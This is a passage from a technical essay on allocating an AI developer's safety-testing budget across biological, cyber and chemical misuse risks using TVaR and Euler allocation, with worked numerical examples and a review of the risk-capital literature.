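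The correction also prevents sudden jumps when the confidence level changes. Raising the level from 96.7% to 97% increases the uncorrected average from 3.1 billion to 96.9 billion, because at the lower level it includes all the years without an attack. The corrected TVaR rises from 93.9 billion to 102.7 billion. Acerbi and Tasche showed that TVaR always changes continuously with the confidence level.

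### When two domains tie

Suppose that a chemical attack also costs 50 billion dollars. At 99%, the developer still has 0.8 of a percentage point of the tail to fill, but 3% of years now have the same 50 billion dollar loss, two thirds of them from cyber attacks and one third from chemical attacks. Tasche's formula divides the 0.8 points in proportion to frequency, so cyber contributes 26.7 billion dollars and chemical 13.3 billion. If the developer used only one type of year instead, that type would contribute all 40 billion and the other nothing. TVaR is 240 billion dollars in every case.

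If every cyber loss grows by 1%, the cyber years rank above the chemical years and fill the available space in the tail, and TVaR rises by 0.4 billion. If every cyber loss shrinks by 1%, chemical years replace them and TVaR doesn't change. The slope is therefore 40 for increases in cyber losses and 0 for decreases. TVaR has a kink at this point, so Euler allocation, which uses the derivative, has no single answer.

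*RiskTrace* (Sui and Tang, 2026) studies kinks like this in eleven rules that banks, insurers and clearing houses use to set capital and margin. Its smallest case is a rule that sets capital equal to the larger of two positions, both of size 1. Any split between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a valid set of contributions, although removing either position alone would leave the capital unchanged. When TVaR is calculated from a finite list of scenarios, each scenario worse than the VaR has a fixed weight, and the remaining weight can be divided in any proportion among the scenarios tied at the VaR.

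Every split of this kind adds up to the total, but so can incorrect ones. Sui and Tang give an example in which a calculation uses the same tied quantity twice and breaks the tie differently each time. The resulting contributions, 2 and −1, add up to the correct total of 1, even though no small change in the positions could produce them. A developer that checks only whether its shares sum to 100% would miss this kind of error.

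Ties are likely in practice because experts tend to give round numbers. Much sorting software keeps tied rows in their original order, so if a file lists cyber years before chemical ones, the whole 40 billion is attributed to cyber. Averaging over the tied years avoids this. Even without an exact tie, a small change in losses can shift the whole contribution. If cyber losses are 50 billion, raising the chemical loss from 49 billion to 51 billion raises the chemical contribution from zero to 40.8 billion and reduces the cyber contribution to zero. The change becomes gradual only if the model gives each attack a wide range of possible losses.

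A more serious failure occurs when a developer adds something to TVaR, because the Euler contributions may then no longer sum to the total. They fail to do so in seven of the eleven rules that Sui and Tang examined, though TVaR computed from a list of scenarios is not one of the seven. The usual causes are fixed amounts, caps, multipliers that grow with the size of a position, and surcharges that switch on at a threshold. Suppose a developer adds a reserve of 20 billion dollars for scenarios that nobody has written down, raising the total from 240 to 260 billion. Doubling every modelled loss would no longer double the total, and the contributions would still sum to 240 billion, leaving 20 billion assigned to no domain. A surcharge that begins when a model reaches a certain capability tier would make the total jump at the boundary. Sui and Tang show that the Shapley value can still divide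 a total that jumps, but the total must be recalculated for every subset of domains. The Shapley value would not divide the reserve, because Shapley values sum only to the difference between the full total and the total with no domains, here 240 of the 260 billion. The developer would have to decide separately how to split the other 20 billion.

### Choosing the confidence level

The example gives very different shares at four commonly used levels, with no change in the model.

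| Confidence level | TVaR (billion dollars) | Biological | Cyber | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 62 | 64.5% | 32.3% | 3.2% |
| 97.5% | 121.2 | 66.0% | 33.0% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 240 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The shares at 95% are the same as those from expected loss. This happens whenever all the catastrophes together are rarer than $1-\alpha$ and losses are otherwise zero. To prove it, suppose that losses are never negative and that $\Pr(S>0) \le 1-\alpha$. Then the total is zero in at least a fraction $\alpha$ of years, so the VaR is zero. In the formula for $C_i$, the second term vanishes, because no domain has a loss when the total is zero. The first term is $E[X_i\,\mathbf 1_{\{S>0\}}]$, which is simply $E[X_i]$. Hence

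$$C_i = \frac{E[X_i]}{1-\alpha} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{C_i}{\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha(S)} = \frac{E[X_i]}{E[S]}.$$

When the tail is wide enough to include every year with a loss and some years without one, averaging over it only rescales the expected loss, so the confidence level doesn't affect the shares. In the example, an attack happens in 3.2% of years, so every confidence level up to 96.8% gives the shares in the first row. Within that range, the rule is no more averse to extreme losses than a rule based on expected loss.

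The threshold is higher for rarer catastrophes. If misuse catastrophes of all kinds had a combined probability of 0.5% a year, TVaR at 99% would give the same shares as expected loss, and the developer would have to go above 99.5% for the tail rule to make any difference. Levels borrowed from finance are a poor guide because banks have some market and operational losses every year, so their tails contain only a fraction of the bad outcomes. The Basel rules for market risk use TVaR at 97.5%, and Targino and colleagues give 99.9% as the level at which banks calculate VaR for operational risk, such as fraud and system failures.

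At the other extreme, biological attacks receive the whole budget at levels of 99.8% and above, because they are the only events left in the tail. The rule's split differs from both this and the expected-loss split only between 96.8% and 99.8%. The shares change quickly in that range, and the biological share is already 93% at 99.5%. The developer can't derive the level mathematically, because it depends on how much extra weight they want to give the largest events. It would be sensible to find the combined probability of all the catastrophes first, since this determines which levels can give a different split from expected loss.

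Allocating VaR itself can leave the larger of two risks with no share. The Euler contribution to VaR is a domain's average loss in years when the total exactly equals the VaR, so the allocation depends on a single point of the distribution. Holden (2024), in *Some Properties of Euler Capital Allocation*, considers two independent risks, each with a probability of 0.75%, that would lose 200 and 100. The 99% VaR of the total is 100, and the total equals 100 only when the smaller risk occurs alone, so the smaller risk receives the entire allocation. TVaR at the same level assigns about 85% to the larger risk. In the misuse example, allocating VaR at 99% would assign everything to cyberattacks.

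TVaR contributions can also mislead, though less seriously, because they average over very different years. The contributions at 99% are 200 billion for biological attacks and 40 billion for cyberattacks, but no single year has those losses. A fifth of the tail years have a biological attack costing 1,000 billion, and the rest have a cyberattack costing 50 billion. *Modality for Scenario Analysis and Maximum Likelihood Allocation* (Koike and Hofert, 2022) illustrates the problem with two units that together lose 35. An equal split of 17.5 each fits well if the units usually lose similar amounts, but if one or the other usually bears nearly all of the loss, that unit is left far short of capital. This matters less for a spending budget, since the money pays for tests and doesn't have to cover the loss.

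Calderín-Ojeda, Chen and Tan (2026), in *Capital allocation and tail central moments*, call allocation by TVaR "arguably the most popular capital allocation method", but object that it ignores how widely losses vary within the tail. The simplest rule in the family they propose divides the variance of the tail losses instead. In the misuse example, this rule would give biological attacks 105% and cyberattacks −5%, which is unusable as a budget because a team can't receive a negative share.

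### When attacks coincide

The example has so far allowed at most one attack a year. At the opposite extreme, a biological attack might occur only in years with a chemical attack, and a chemical attack only in years with a cyberattack. With the probabilities unchanged, 1% of years have a cyberattack alone, 0.8% have a cyberattack and a chemical attack that together cost 60 billion dollars, and 0.2% have all three, at a cost of 1,060 billion. The last two groups make up the worst 1% of years. TVaR at 99% rises to 260 billion, with shares of 76.9% for biological attacks, 19.2% for cyberattacks and 3.8% for chemical attacks. Chemical attacks are no more frequent or harmful than before, but their share is no longer zero because every one of the worst years now includes one.

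The contributions are $200 billion, $50 billion and $10 billion. Each equals the domain's stand-alone TVaR, which is the TVaR it would have if the other domains did not exist. Tasche shows that an Euler contribution can never exceed the stand-alone TVaR, because pooling risks never increases TVaR. The losses here are also comonotonic, meaning that they all rise, or at least never fall, with a single underlying variable, which could be how badly a shared set of safeguards fails. For comonotonic losses, the TVaR of the total is the sum of the stand-alone TVaRs. The contributions therefore have the same sum as the stand-alone TVaRs, and since no contribution can exceed its stand-alone TVaR, each must equal it.

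For these probabilities and losses, TVaR ranges from 240 billion when attacks never coincide to 260 billion when losses are comonotonic. Any year with a biological attack is always among the worst 1%, so the biological contribution stays at 200 billion and its share stays between 76.9% and 83.3%. Dependence would matter more if no domain dominated the others, or if simultaneous attacks did more damage than separate ones.

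The contributions also depend only on the damage each attack does, not on whether one attack enabled another. If the cyberattack made the other attacks possible, preventing it would avoid the full 1,060 billion in the worst years, but the cyber share would still be 19.2%.

### Simulation error and faster methods

The example needs no simulation because a spreadsheet can list all its outcomes. A realistic model, with dozens of scenarios and a range of losses for each, would need one. A contribution is an average over a rare event, as Targino and colleagues emphasise, so a naive simulation at the 99% level uses only one in every 100 simulated years.

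If $k$ simulated events determine a contribution, its relative error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. A simulation of 100,000 years contains 200 biological attacks, so the error is about 7%. An error of that size would move the biological share from 83.3% to roughly 82% or 84.5%. Ten million years would contain 20,000 biological attacks and cut the error to 0.7%. These figures assume that every biological attack costs the same. If costs vary, the error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+c^2}$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the cost divided by its mean. This formula fails when the variance of the cost is infinite, as it can be for the heavy-tailed losses in the previous section.

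Importance sampling reduces the waste by simulating bad years more often than they would occur and then giving them less weight. The developer could raise the probability of a biological attack from 0.002 to 0.2 and weight each year with an attack by 0.01 when taking averages. Years without a biological attack would get a weight of 0.998/0.8, or about 1.25, because the simulation now produces too few of them. A run of 100,000 years would then contain about 20,000 biological attacks and achieve the accuracy that previously took ten million years.

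Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from a year that is already in the tail and repeatedly makes small changes to it, accepting or rejecting each one so that the chain visits tail years in proportion to their probability. Every step is usable, but neighbouring steps resemble each other and so carry less information than independent draws. Holden tested both methods on a portfolio of 90 assets and estimated that importance sampling was about ten times as efficient as plain simulation and the Markov chain about a hundred times. These factors come from counting usable draws and arithmetic operations. The estimates of individual contributions varied about as much under importance sampling as under plain simulation, and somewhat more with the Markov chain, which used a tenth as many draws. Holden was estimating contributions to VaR, for which the total must equal one exact value. Plain simulation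 works much better for TVaR, so the gains there would probably be smaller.

According to Koike and Hofert, the performance of Markov chain methods depends strongly on the number of separate clusters of likely outcomes and on how heavy the tails are. This is a serious problem for misuse, because the tail at 99% consists of biological years and cyber years with nothing in between. A chain moving from one to the other in small steps would have to pass through a year with no attack, which is outside the tail, or a year with both, which the example rules out. A chain that started in a cyber year would therefore stay among cyber years, and its estimate of the cyber share would be 100%.

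The sequential Monte Carlo method of Targino and colleagues moves a population of simulated years through a series of distributions that gradually approach the tail. One could start with all years, then narrow to the worst 20%, the worst 5% and finally the worst 1%, copying and slightly altering the surviving years at each stage. A large population that starts with both kinds of attack is less likely than a single chain to lose one of them. For a developer with a handful of domains, importance sampling is probably enough, because the developer already knows which events need to be sampled more often.

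### Uncertain inputs

All these methods reduce the error from simulating too few years, but none of them improves the probabilities that go into the model. In the original example at 99%, if the annual probability of a biological attack is $p$, and $p$ is no more than 1%, the biological share is

$$\frac{1000\,p}{1000\,p + 50\,(0.01-p)}.$$

| Biological probability in a year | TVaR at 99% (billion dollars) | Biological share |
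|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 55 | 9% |
| 0.0005 | 97.5 | 51% |
| 0.002 | 240 | 83% |
| 0.005 | 525 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 100% |

Raising the probability from 0.0005 to 0.005 raises the share by 44 percentage points, while the error from simulating 100,000 years moves it by about one point. A tenfold range is also modest for this field. Over the range from the first row of the table to the last, the biological share could be almost any value. Those two rows mark the middle half of the outbreak forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected before the Active Site trial. The forecasts cover more than AI misuse, so they aren't estimates of $p$, but they give an idea of how far informed people disagree.

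The size of the loss matters just as much. At the lowest price per death in the previous section, a biological attack costs less than a cyberattack. Cyberattacks would then make up all of the worst 1%, and the biological share would drop from 83% to zero.

A developer also has to decide how to combine conflicting estimates. Suppose two equally credible advisers put the biological probability at 0.0005 and 0.005. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.00275 and a biological share of 88%. Calculating a share from each estimate gives 51% and 95%, which average 73%. The first method is correct for the TVaR of the coming year, because the chance of an attack in that year is the average of the two estimates. But reporting only the 88% share would hide how much the answer depends on which adviser is right.

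In *Fair Estimation of Capital Risk Allocation*, Bielecki, Cialenco and colleagues (2019) remark that the literature has largely neglected how to estimate risk, as opposed to how to define it. They call an estimate of the contributions fair if, once each unit holds the capital assigned to it, every unit breaks even on average in the worst cases for the whole portfolio. They also propose two ways to check an estimate against later results. Both the estimates and the checks rely on a record of past gains and losses. A developer has no such record for catastrophic misuse, and can do little more than recalculate the shares for every set of inputs that its experts find plausible.

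## What the axioms guarantee, and to whom

The case for the tail rule rests on the axioms that lead to Euler allocation, so better estimates of misuse losses would not show that the rule is the right way to use them. Most of these axioms matter to a business unit that pays for the risk it creates, and an evaluation team is not in that position.

### The four coherence axioms

In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four axioms for a measure of risk $\rho$, and called a measure that satisfies all four coherent. With losses counted as positive numbers, the axioms are:

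- Monotonicity: if $X \le Y$ in every outcome, then $\rho(X) \le \rho(Y)$.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss $c$ adds exactly $c$ to the risk, so $\rho(X+c)=\rho(X)+c$.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda X)=\lambda\rho(X)$ for every $\lambda>0$.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(X+Y)\le\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$, so pooling never increases risk.

The first three axioms are easy to check for TVaR, which at 99% is the average loss in the worst 1,000 years of a list of 100,000. Raising the loss in some years cannot lower that average, adding 5 to every year's loss raises it by 5, and doubling every loss doubles it.

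For subadditivity, let $A$ be the worst 1,000 years for the total $X+Y$. The average of $X$ over those years can't exceed its average over its own worst 1,000 years, and the same is true of $Y$. Hence

$$\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha(X+Y)=E[X\mid A]+E[Y\mid A]\le\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha(X)+\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha(Y).$$

VaR fails this test. In Holden's example from the previous section, each risk has a 99% VaR of zero on its own, but the pair has a VaR of 100.

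Positive homogeneity is the most debatable of the four axioms for catastrophic misuse. It makes an attack that kills two million people count twice as much as one that kills a million. Anyone who thinks the largest catastrophes are worse than their death tolls, perhaps because society might not recover, has to include that in the loss figures beforehand.

### Three arguments for the same formula

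Denault's game between the units of a firm rests on three axioms for dividing the total. The most important is "no undercut", which says that no group of units $M$ should pay more than it would as a separate firm:

$$\sum_{i\in M}C_i\le\rho\Bigl(\sum_{i\in M}X_i\Bigr).$$

In the illustrative example at 99%, the biological, cyber and chemical contributions are 200, 40 and 0 billion dollars, against stand-alone TVaRs of 200, 50 and 10 billion. Cyber and chemical would have a TVaR of 50 billion as a separate group but contribute only 40 billion, so they would not gain by leaving, and neither would any other group.

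Denault's players are also divisible. As Boonen, De Waegenaere and Norde (2019) explain, no division should have a reason to withdraw from the firm either fully or in part. This stronger condition leads to the Euler formula. If a fraction $\lambda_i$ of each unit joins a breakaway group, the group must not be able to save money, so

$$\sum_i\lambda_iC_i\le\rho\Bigl(\sum_i\lambda_iX_i\Bigr).$$

Both sides scale together, so the inequality holds for all positive $\lambda_i$, including those above 1. The right side minus the left is therefore never negative, and it is zero when every $\lambda_i$ equals 1, because the contributions add up to the total. A smooth function has zero slope at such a minimum, so each $C_i$ must equal the derivative of $\rho$ with respect to $\lambda_i$ at that point.

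Under Denault's second axiom, riskless allocation, a unit whose loss is known in advance should be allocated exactly that loss. Under the third, symmetry, two units should be allocated the same amount if either one would add as much risk as the other to any group that contains neither. Buch and Dorfleitner, in *Coherent risk measures, coherent capital allocations, and the gradient allocation principle*, showed that Euler allocation satisfies no undercut and riskless allocation for any coherent measure that is smooth enough. It satisfies symmetry only if the measure is linear, in which case pooling never reduces risk, and TVaR is not linear. In their counterexample, two independent risks each have a stand-alone TVaR of 1.33, but Euler allocation assigns them contributions of 0.98 and 0.96.

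The gap can be larger for rare losses. Suppose one domain has a 0.2% chance of losing 250 billion dollars, another has a 2% chance of losing 50 billion, and the two losses never occur in the same year. Each domain has a 99% TVaR of 50 billion, but the first contributes 50 billion to the total of 90 billion and the second contributes 40 billion, so the domain with the rarer, larger loss receives more. Buch and Dorfleitner conclude that symmetry is too restrictive an axiom. Csóka and Pintér (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation* that some natural fairness requirements conflict under coherent measures anyway.

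Kalkbrener reached the same formula without a game. The allocation must be linear, so that the contribution of a combined unit is the sum of its parts' contributions. It must also be diversifying, so that no contribution exceeds the unit's stand-alone risk. A third, more technical axiom requires that small changes in the portfolio barely change the contributions. Treat the whole firm plus a small extra slice $h$ of unit $i$ as a single unit. By linearity its contribution is $\rho(S)+hC_i$, and by diversification this is at most $\rho(S+hX_i)$. Removing a slice instead gives a bound on the other side:

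$$\frac{\rho(S)-\rho(S-hX_i)}{h}\le C_i\le\frac{\rho(S+hX_i)-\rho(S)}{h}.$$

If the derivative exists, both bounds approach it as $h$ shrinks, so $C_i$ must equal it. Kalkbrener used the Hahn–Banach theorem to show that a suitable allocation exists. For a measure that is subadditive and scales with losses, the theorem gives a linear function that equals the measure at $S$ and never exceeds it elsewhere.

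For lenders, Tasche notes, the diversification axiom means that a loan's contribution can never exceed its face value. VaR does not guarantee this, and Kalkbrener, Lotter and Overbeck, in *Sensible and efficient capital allocation for credit portfolios*, found problems with VaR-based allocation when they tried it on a sample portfolio.

Tasche's argument about which unit to expand follows from a short calculation. Let $m_i$ be a unit's expected profit, $m$ the firm's, and $\rho_i$ the derivative of total risk with respect to the unit's scale. Expanding the unit slightly changes the firm's return on risk at the rate

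$$\frac{m_i\,\rho-m\,\rho_i}{\rho^2},$$

which is positive exactly when $m_i/\rho_i$ exceeds $m/\rho$, if both risks are positive. Suppose a firm expects a profit of 12 on a risk of 100, and one unit expects a profit of 4 with a derivative of 30. The unit's return is 13.3%, above the firm's 12%, and expanding it by 1% raises the firm's return to 12.004%. If head office charged the unit for a risk of 40 instead, the unit would appear to earn 10% and head office would shrink it by mistake. Any charge other than the derivative causes an error of this kind at some level of profit.

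*Suitability of Capital Allocations for Performance Measurement* (Kromer and Overbeck, 2014) shows that when the risk measure has kinks, suitable charges still exist under a slightly weaker definition of a correct signal, but there may be many of them. If cyberattacks and chemical attacks cause equal losses, as in the previous section's tie, Tasche's argument does not determine which of the possible splits to use.

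### Why TVaR suits risks with a common cause

These arguments justify taking a derivative, but many coherent measures have one. Wang and Zitikis gave a reason in 2021 for choosing TVaR in particular. They call an event a tail event of a loss if the loss is at least as large in every outcome inside the event as in any outcome outside it. Their main axiom, "no reward for concentration", requires some event $A$ such that

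$$\rho(X+Y)=\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$$

whenever $A$ is a tail event of both $X$ and $Y$. A regulator who adopts this axiom gives no discount for pooling two risks that do their worst in the same circumstances. Wang and Zitikis proved that, up to a constant multiplier, TVaR is the only measure that satisfies this axiom and three others. One of the three is monotonicity. Another is that risk depends only on the probability distribution of losses, and the last is that increasingly accurate approximations of a loss must not understate its risk in the limit.

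A safeguard failure fits this definition well. Suppose a model's safeguards fail in 1% of years and attacks occur only in those years. After a failure, there is a 20% chance of a biological attack costing $1,000 billion and, independently, a 50% chance of a cyberattack costing $50 billion. Both attacks happen in only a tenth of the failure years, but the failure is a tail event of both losses. The TVaR of the combined loss at 99% is therefore $225 billion, the sum of the stand-alone TVaRs of $200 billion and $25 billion, with no discount.

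The result depends on matching the confidence level to the probability of failure. At 99.5%, the stand-alone figures are 400 billion and 50 billion, but the total is 440 billion, because the worst 0.5% of years for one domain are no longer the worst for the other. At 99%, where the match is exact, the shares are the same as those from expected loss, for the reason given in the previous section. A developer in this position would have a principled argument for using TVaR to measure the total but would gain nothing by using it to divide the total.

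Han, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, thought the axiom too strong because it imposes addition in advance. They replaced it with concentration aversion. If two portfolios differ only in how their losses coincide, with the distribution of each loss unchanged, the measured risk must be at least as high when the losses share the tail event as when they don't. Because this condition compares two portfolios, it also makes sense for someone who only wants to rank risks. Measures that depend only on the distribution of losses and satisfy concentration aversion are functions of TVaR and the mean. Adding monotonicity, translation invariance and the condition on approximations leaves only TVaR.

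Whether a developer should accept concentration aversion depends on whether harms are worse when they come together. A bank has good reason to think so, because the same capital has to cover every loss in a bad year. For misuse, two simultaneous attacks might overwhelm hospitals that could have handled either one alone. But someone who cares only about the average number of deaths would be indifferent to the timing. Han and colleagues cite a proof by Wang and Wu that only functions of the mean are unaffected by whether losses coincide, so that person should divide the budget according to expected loss.

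### When the units are evaluation teams

Full allocation still holds when the recipients are evaluation teams, because the shares add up to 100% whoever receives them. That is a weak argument for the tail rule, since shares based on headcount would also add up to 100%.

Linearity is more useful because it means that merging teams doesn't change their total share of the budget. If the developer merges its cyber and chemical teams, their combined tail contribution stays at 40 billion dollars. Dividing the budget by stand-alone TVaR would cut their combined share from 23% to 20%, which would give their managers a reason to resist a sensible merger. Linearity assumes that losses add up, which may not be true of combined attacks. The work of testing may not add up either. An evaluation of how well a model carries out long tasks on a computer could inform both the cyber and the biological assessments,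 and the tail rule doesn't specify whose budget should pay for it.

The no-undercut axiom loses most of its purpose when applied to evaluation teams. It protects someone who bears losses and could leave to avoid them. An insurer might sell a line of business, for example, and the buyer would take over its losses. A biological evaluation team doesn't bear the losses from a biological attack. If the team resigned, or an outside evaluator declined the contract, the model would still have the same capabilities, and the public would face the same risk with less information about it.

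The inequality also puts a ceiling on each contribution, which suits a unit that pays a charge, but a team that receives money from a spending budget wants a floor. In the example, pooling reduces the cyber and chemical contributions to 10 billion dollars each below their stand-alone risks. This is a saving for an insurer, but if the developer distributes 24 million dollars in proportion to the contributions, the chemical team gets nothing and no undercut is still satisfied. Riskless allocation has an equally odd effect, because it gives part of the testing budget to a domain whose loss is certain, even though further tests might not help to establish the size of that loss.

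Tasche's result requires an expected profit and a position that the firm can expand. A capability evaluation produces information, which has value but no obvious profit to enter in the formula. Doubling an evaluation team's budget also doesn't double the losses in its domain, and may reduce them. The derivative in the tail rule measures how total risk responds when losses grow, but a manager setting budgets needs to know how it responds to spending.

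The theorem could apply to the developer's products. A company might sell security firms access to a model's hacking skills, with each new customer adding revenue and raising the risk of misuse. Charging that product for its contribution to tail risk would show whether expanding it improves the company's return on risk. The charge would fall on the people who sell access, and the evaluation team would supply the measurements.

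### Whether to divide the whole total

Merton and Perold (1993), in *Theory of Risk Capital in Financial Firms*, argued that a firm should not allocate all its risk capital to its individual businesses, because doing so can distort how profitable each one appears. They considered decisions to add or drop a whole business, for which the relevant quantity is the firm's total risk with the business minus its total risk without it.

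In the misuse example, removing biological attacks would reduce TVaR at 99% from 240 to 50 billion dollars, saving 190 billion. Removing cyberattacks would save 32 billion, and removing chemical attacks would save nothing. These savings add up to 222 billion, 18 billion less than the total, and that remainder belongs to no single domain. The biological saving is below the tail contribution of 200 billion because cyberattack years would move into the worst 1%. The 190 billion is the right figure for a developer deciding whether to remove all of a model's biological knowledge. Tasche proved that these savings never exceed the Euler contributions when the measure is smooth and coherent, and warns that scaling them up to match the total is generally misleading about which units to expand.

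In *Capital Allocation for Insurance Companies*, Gründl and Schmeiser (2007) examined a well-known method that Myers and Read had proposed for pricing insurance. They found that, within the method's own model, an insurer could set prices without allocating capital at all, and that the method's allocation could lead to inappropriate prices if holding capital was costly.

Erel, Myers and Read (2013) replied in *A Theory of Risk Capital*. They agree that nobody needs to allocate capital that costs nothing, but they reject the view that its cost is a fixed overhead. If a risky line expands, the firm must raise more capital, take it from safer lines, or let its creditors bear a greater risk of default. Without a charge or a limit, managers of risky lines could expand and ignore these consequences. Erel and colleagues accept that marginal allocations can't settle whether to add or drop a whole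 business, and that the firm must recalculate them after any large change. Perold (2005) had already moved towards marginal charges too, recommending that a firm subtract from each project's value a cost that reflects the project's marginal contribution to the risk of the whole firm.

The reply is persuasive for units that create risk, and it would support a charge or limit on an AI company's products. It doesn't show that TVaR should set the charge, because Erel and colleagues use a different quantity, the value of the firm's option to default on its debts. It also isn't a reason to fund evaluation teams in proportion to risk. A fixed testing budget has to be divided, but that alone doesn't justify any particular division.

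Even an insurer may not want the shares that the tail rule produces. Mohammed, Furman and Su (2021), in *Can a regulatory risk measure induce profit-maximizing risk capital allocations?*, compared it with the rule from Bauer and Zanjani's model, for an insurer whose customers are risk-averse. That rule takes each unit's fraction of the total loss, $R_i=X_i/S$, in every tail year and averages the fractions. If $r_i$ is the unit's share under the tail rule and $\tilde r_i$ its share under the insurer's rule, then

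$$r_i=\tilde r_i+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,S\mid\text{tail})}{\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha(S)}.$$

The two rules agree only if a unit's fraction of the loss is uncorrelated with the size of the loss within the tail. This is true, for example, when the units are statistically interchangeable. It is far from true in the misuse example, where the largest losses are entirely biological. Only a fifth of the tail years have a biological attack, so the insurer's rule would give 20% to biological attacks and 80% to cyberattacks, while the tail rule gives them 83% and 17%.

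Mohammed and colleagues suggest that the insurer's rule reflects a decreasing marginal effect of losses. An AI company's owners could see losses similarly. If liability for a cyberattack costing 50 billion dollars would already bankrupt the company, the owners lose no more in a catastrophe costing 1,000 billion, and the public bears the difference. In that case, it is an advantage that the tail rule departs from what a profit-maximising firm would choose, because the rule counts the additional 950 billion in full.

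## Turning contributions into spending

Whether spending in proportion to tail contributions is a good idea depends on whether the money makes losses smaller, makes attacks rarer or pays for information. The tail rule does not account for these differences. The derivations below apply elementary mathematics to illustrative numbers. They are not published findings, although some closely resemble published results.

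### Spending that makes losses smaller

Some safety money limits the damage an attack does. A developer could, for instance, pay for a team that warns hospitals or software companies at the first sign of an attack. Let $b_i$ be the spending on domain $i$, and suppose that it multiplies every loss there by a factor $\theta_i(b_i)$, which falls as $b_i$ rises. With a total budget $B$, the developer's problem is to minimise

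$$\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha\Bigl(\sum_i \theta_i(b_i)\,X_i\Bigr) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i b_i = B.$$

Let $C_i$ now be the residual contribution, which is the tail contribution after the money has had its effect. Shrinking the losses in domain $i$ by 1% lowers TVaR by about 1% of $C_i$. An extra dollar in that domain therefore lowers TVaR by

$$-\frac{\theta_i'(b_i)}{\theta_i(b_i)}\,C_i=\frac{\varepsilon_i\,C_i}{b_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_i=-\frac{b_i\,\theta_i'(b_i)}{\theta_i(b_i)}.$$

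The elasticity $\varepsilon_i$ is the percentage fall in losses for each 1% rise in spending. At the best split, the last dollar does equal good in every domain that receives money, since otherwise the developer could gain by moving it. Hence

$$b_i = B\,\frac{\varepsilon_i\,C_i}{\sum_j \varepsilon_j\,C_j}.$$

If returns to spending diminish, so that each $\theta_i$ is convex, this condition picks out the true minimum.

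Proportional shares are best only if all the elasticities are equal. Suppose biology has a residual contribution of 83.3% and an elasticity of 0.1, while cyber has a residual contribution of 16.7% and an elasticity of 0.9. The best split then gives biology 35.7% of the budget and cyber 64.3%, even though biology contributes five times as much to the tail.

The formula uses the contributions at the optimum, but a developer can observe only today's. Suppose a developer divides $24 million in proportion to the original contributions, with $20 million for biology and $4 million for cyber. If TVaR is then $240 billion and the elasticities are the same at every level of spending, putting today's contributions into the formula would raise cyber to $15.4 million and cut TVaR to about $230 billion. But the extra money would also shrink the cyber contribution from $40 billion to $12 billion, so the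 last few million would do little to reduce TVaR. Recalculating until the shares stop changing gives biology $13.8 million and cyber $10.2 million, with a TVaR of $225 billion.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives a formula of the same form for the share of national income that should go to preventing human extinction. In that model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the elasticity of the risk with respect to spending, times the risk, times the value of the life that people would lose. With an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the ratio is 1.8%. A large risk alone doesn't justify a large budget, because the ratio is zero if spending doesn't reduce the risk. Jones offers the elasticity of 0.01 as a plausible lower bound, without a measurement to support it. A developer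 would need an elasticity for every domain.

### Spending that makes attacks rarer

Testing usually works differently. If a test uncovers a dangerous capability and the developer blocks it, attacks become less likely, but those that still happen are as bad as before. For events that exclude one another, with probabilities $p_i$ and losses $L_i$, TVaR equals the VaR, written $v$, plus the average excess over it:

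$$\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha(S) = v+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i\,\max(L_i-v,\,0).$$

As long as a small change in $p_i$ leaves $v$ where it is, the gain from lowering $p_i$ is

$$\frac{L_i-v}{1-\alpha}$$

per unit of probability, or zero if $L_i$ is no larger than $v$.

In the illustrative example at 99%, $v$ is $50 billion. Halving the probability of a biological attack from 0.002 to 0.001 lowers TVaR by $95 billion, to $145 billion. Halving the probability of a cyberattack instead leaves TVaR unchanged at $240 billion, although cyberattacks account for 16.7% of it. Years with a biological attack take up 0.2 percentage points of the 1% tail, and the remaining cyber years, now 1% of all years, are still enough to fill the other 0.8. The expected loss nevertheless falls by $0.5 billion a year. A developer that judged its cyber team by TVaR would record no progress after the team had prevented half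 of all cyberattacks.

The gains are also uneven. Cutting the cyber probability from 2% to 0.8% does not reduce TVaR. Below 0.8%, chemical years costing $10 billion begin to replace cyber years in the tail, and eliminating the remaining cyberattacks lowers TVaR by $32 billion. A manager who compared only the effect of the next dollar in each domain would never start spending on cyber, even if a cheap programme could eliminate the attacks. Because TVaR is a concave function of the probabilities, a search that improves the split in small steps can stop before finding the best one, so the developer has to compare whole programmes.

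Some experimental evidence supports presenting the choice in that form. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths asked people to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks, and the participants spread the money more evenly than was optimal. Humanity has to survive every risk, so the survival probabilities multiply, and raising one from 4% to 9% can help more than raising another from 40% to 80%. This effect is small when every survival probability is above 90%, as in the misuse example, but their advice still applies. They suggest showing decision-makers complete splits of the budget, each labelled with its effect on total risk, rather than asking about one risk at a time.

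### Objections from security and risk management

Companies and security agencies often set priorities by scoring each hazard as probability times impact. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, simulated such scores under conditions that favoured them, with independent components and projects that did not interact. For a given cost, the simple scores achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction that the best decisions would have. Ranking projects by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except at the very smallest budgets. The 60% doesn't transfer directly to the tail rule, which divides money in proportion to risk instead of ranking projects. But the tail rule also leaves out how much risk each unit of spending would remove, which is harder for a developer to estimate than the risk itself.

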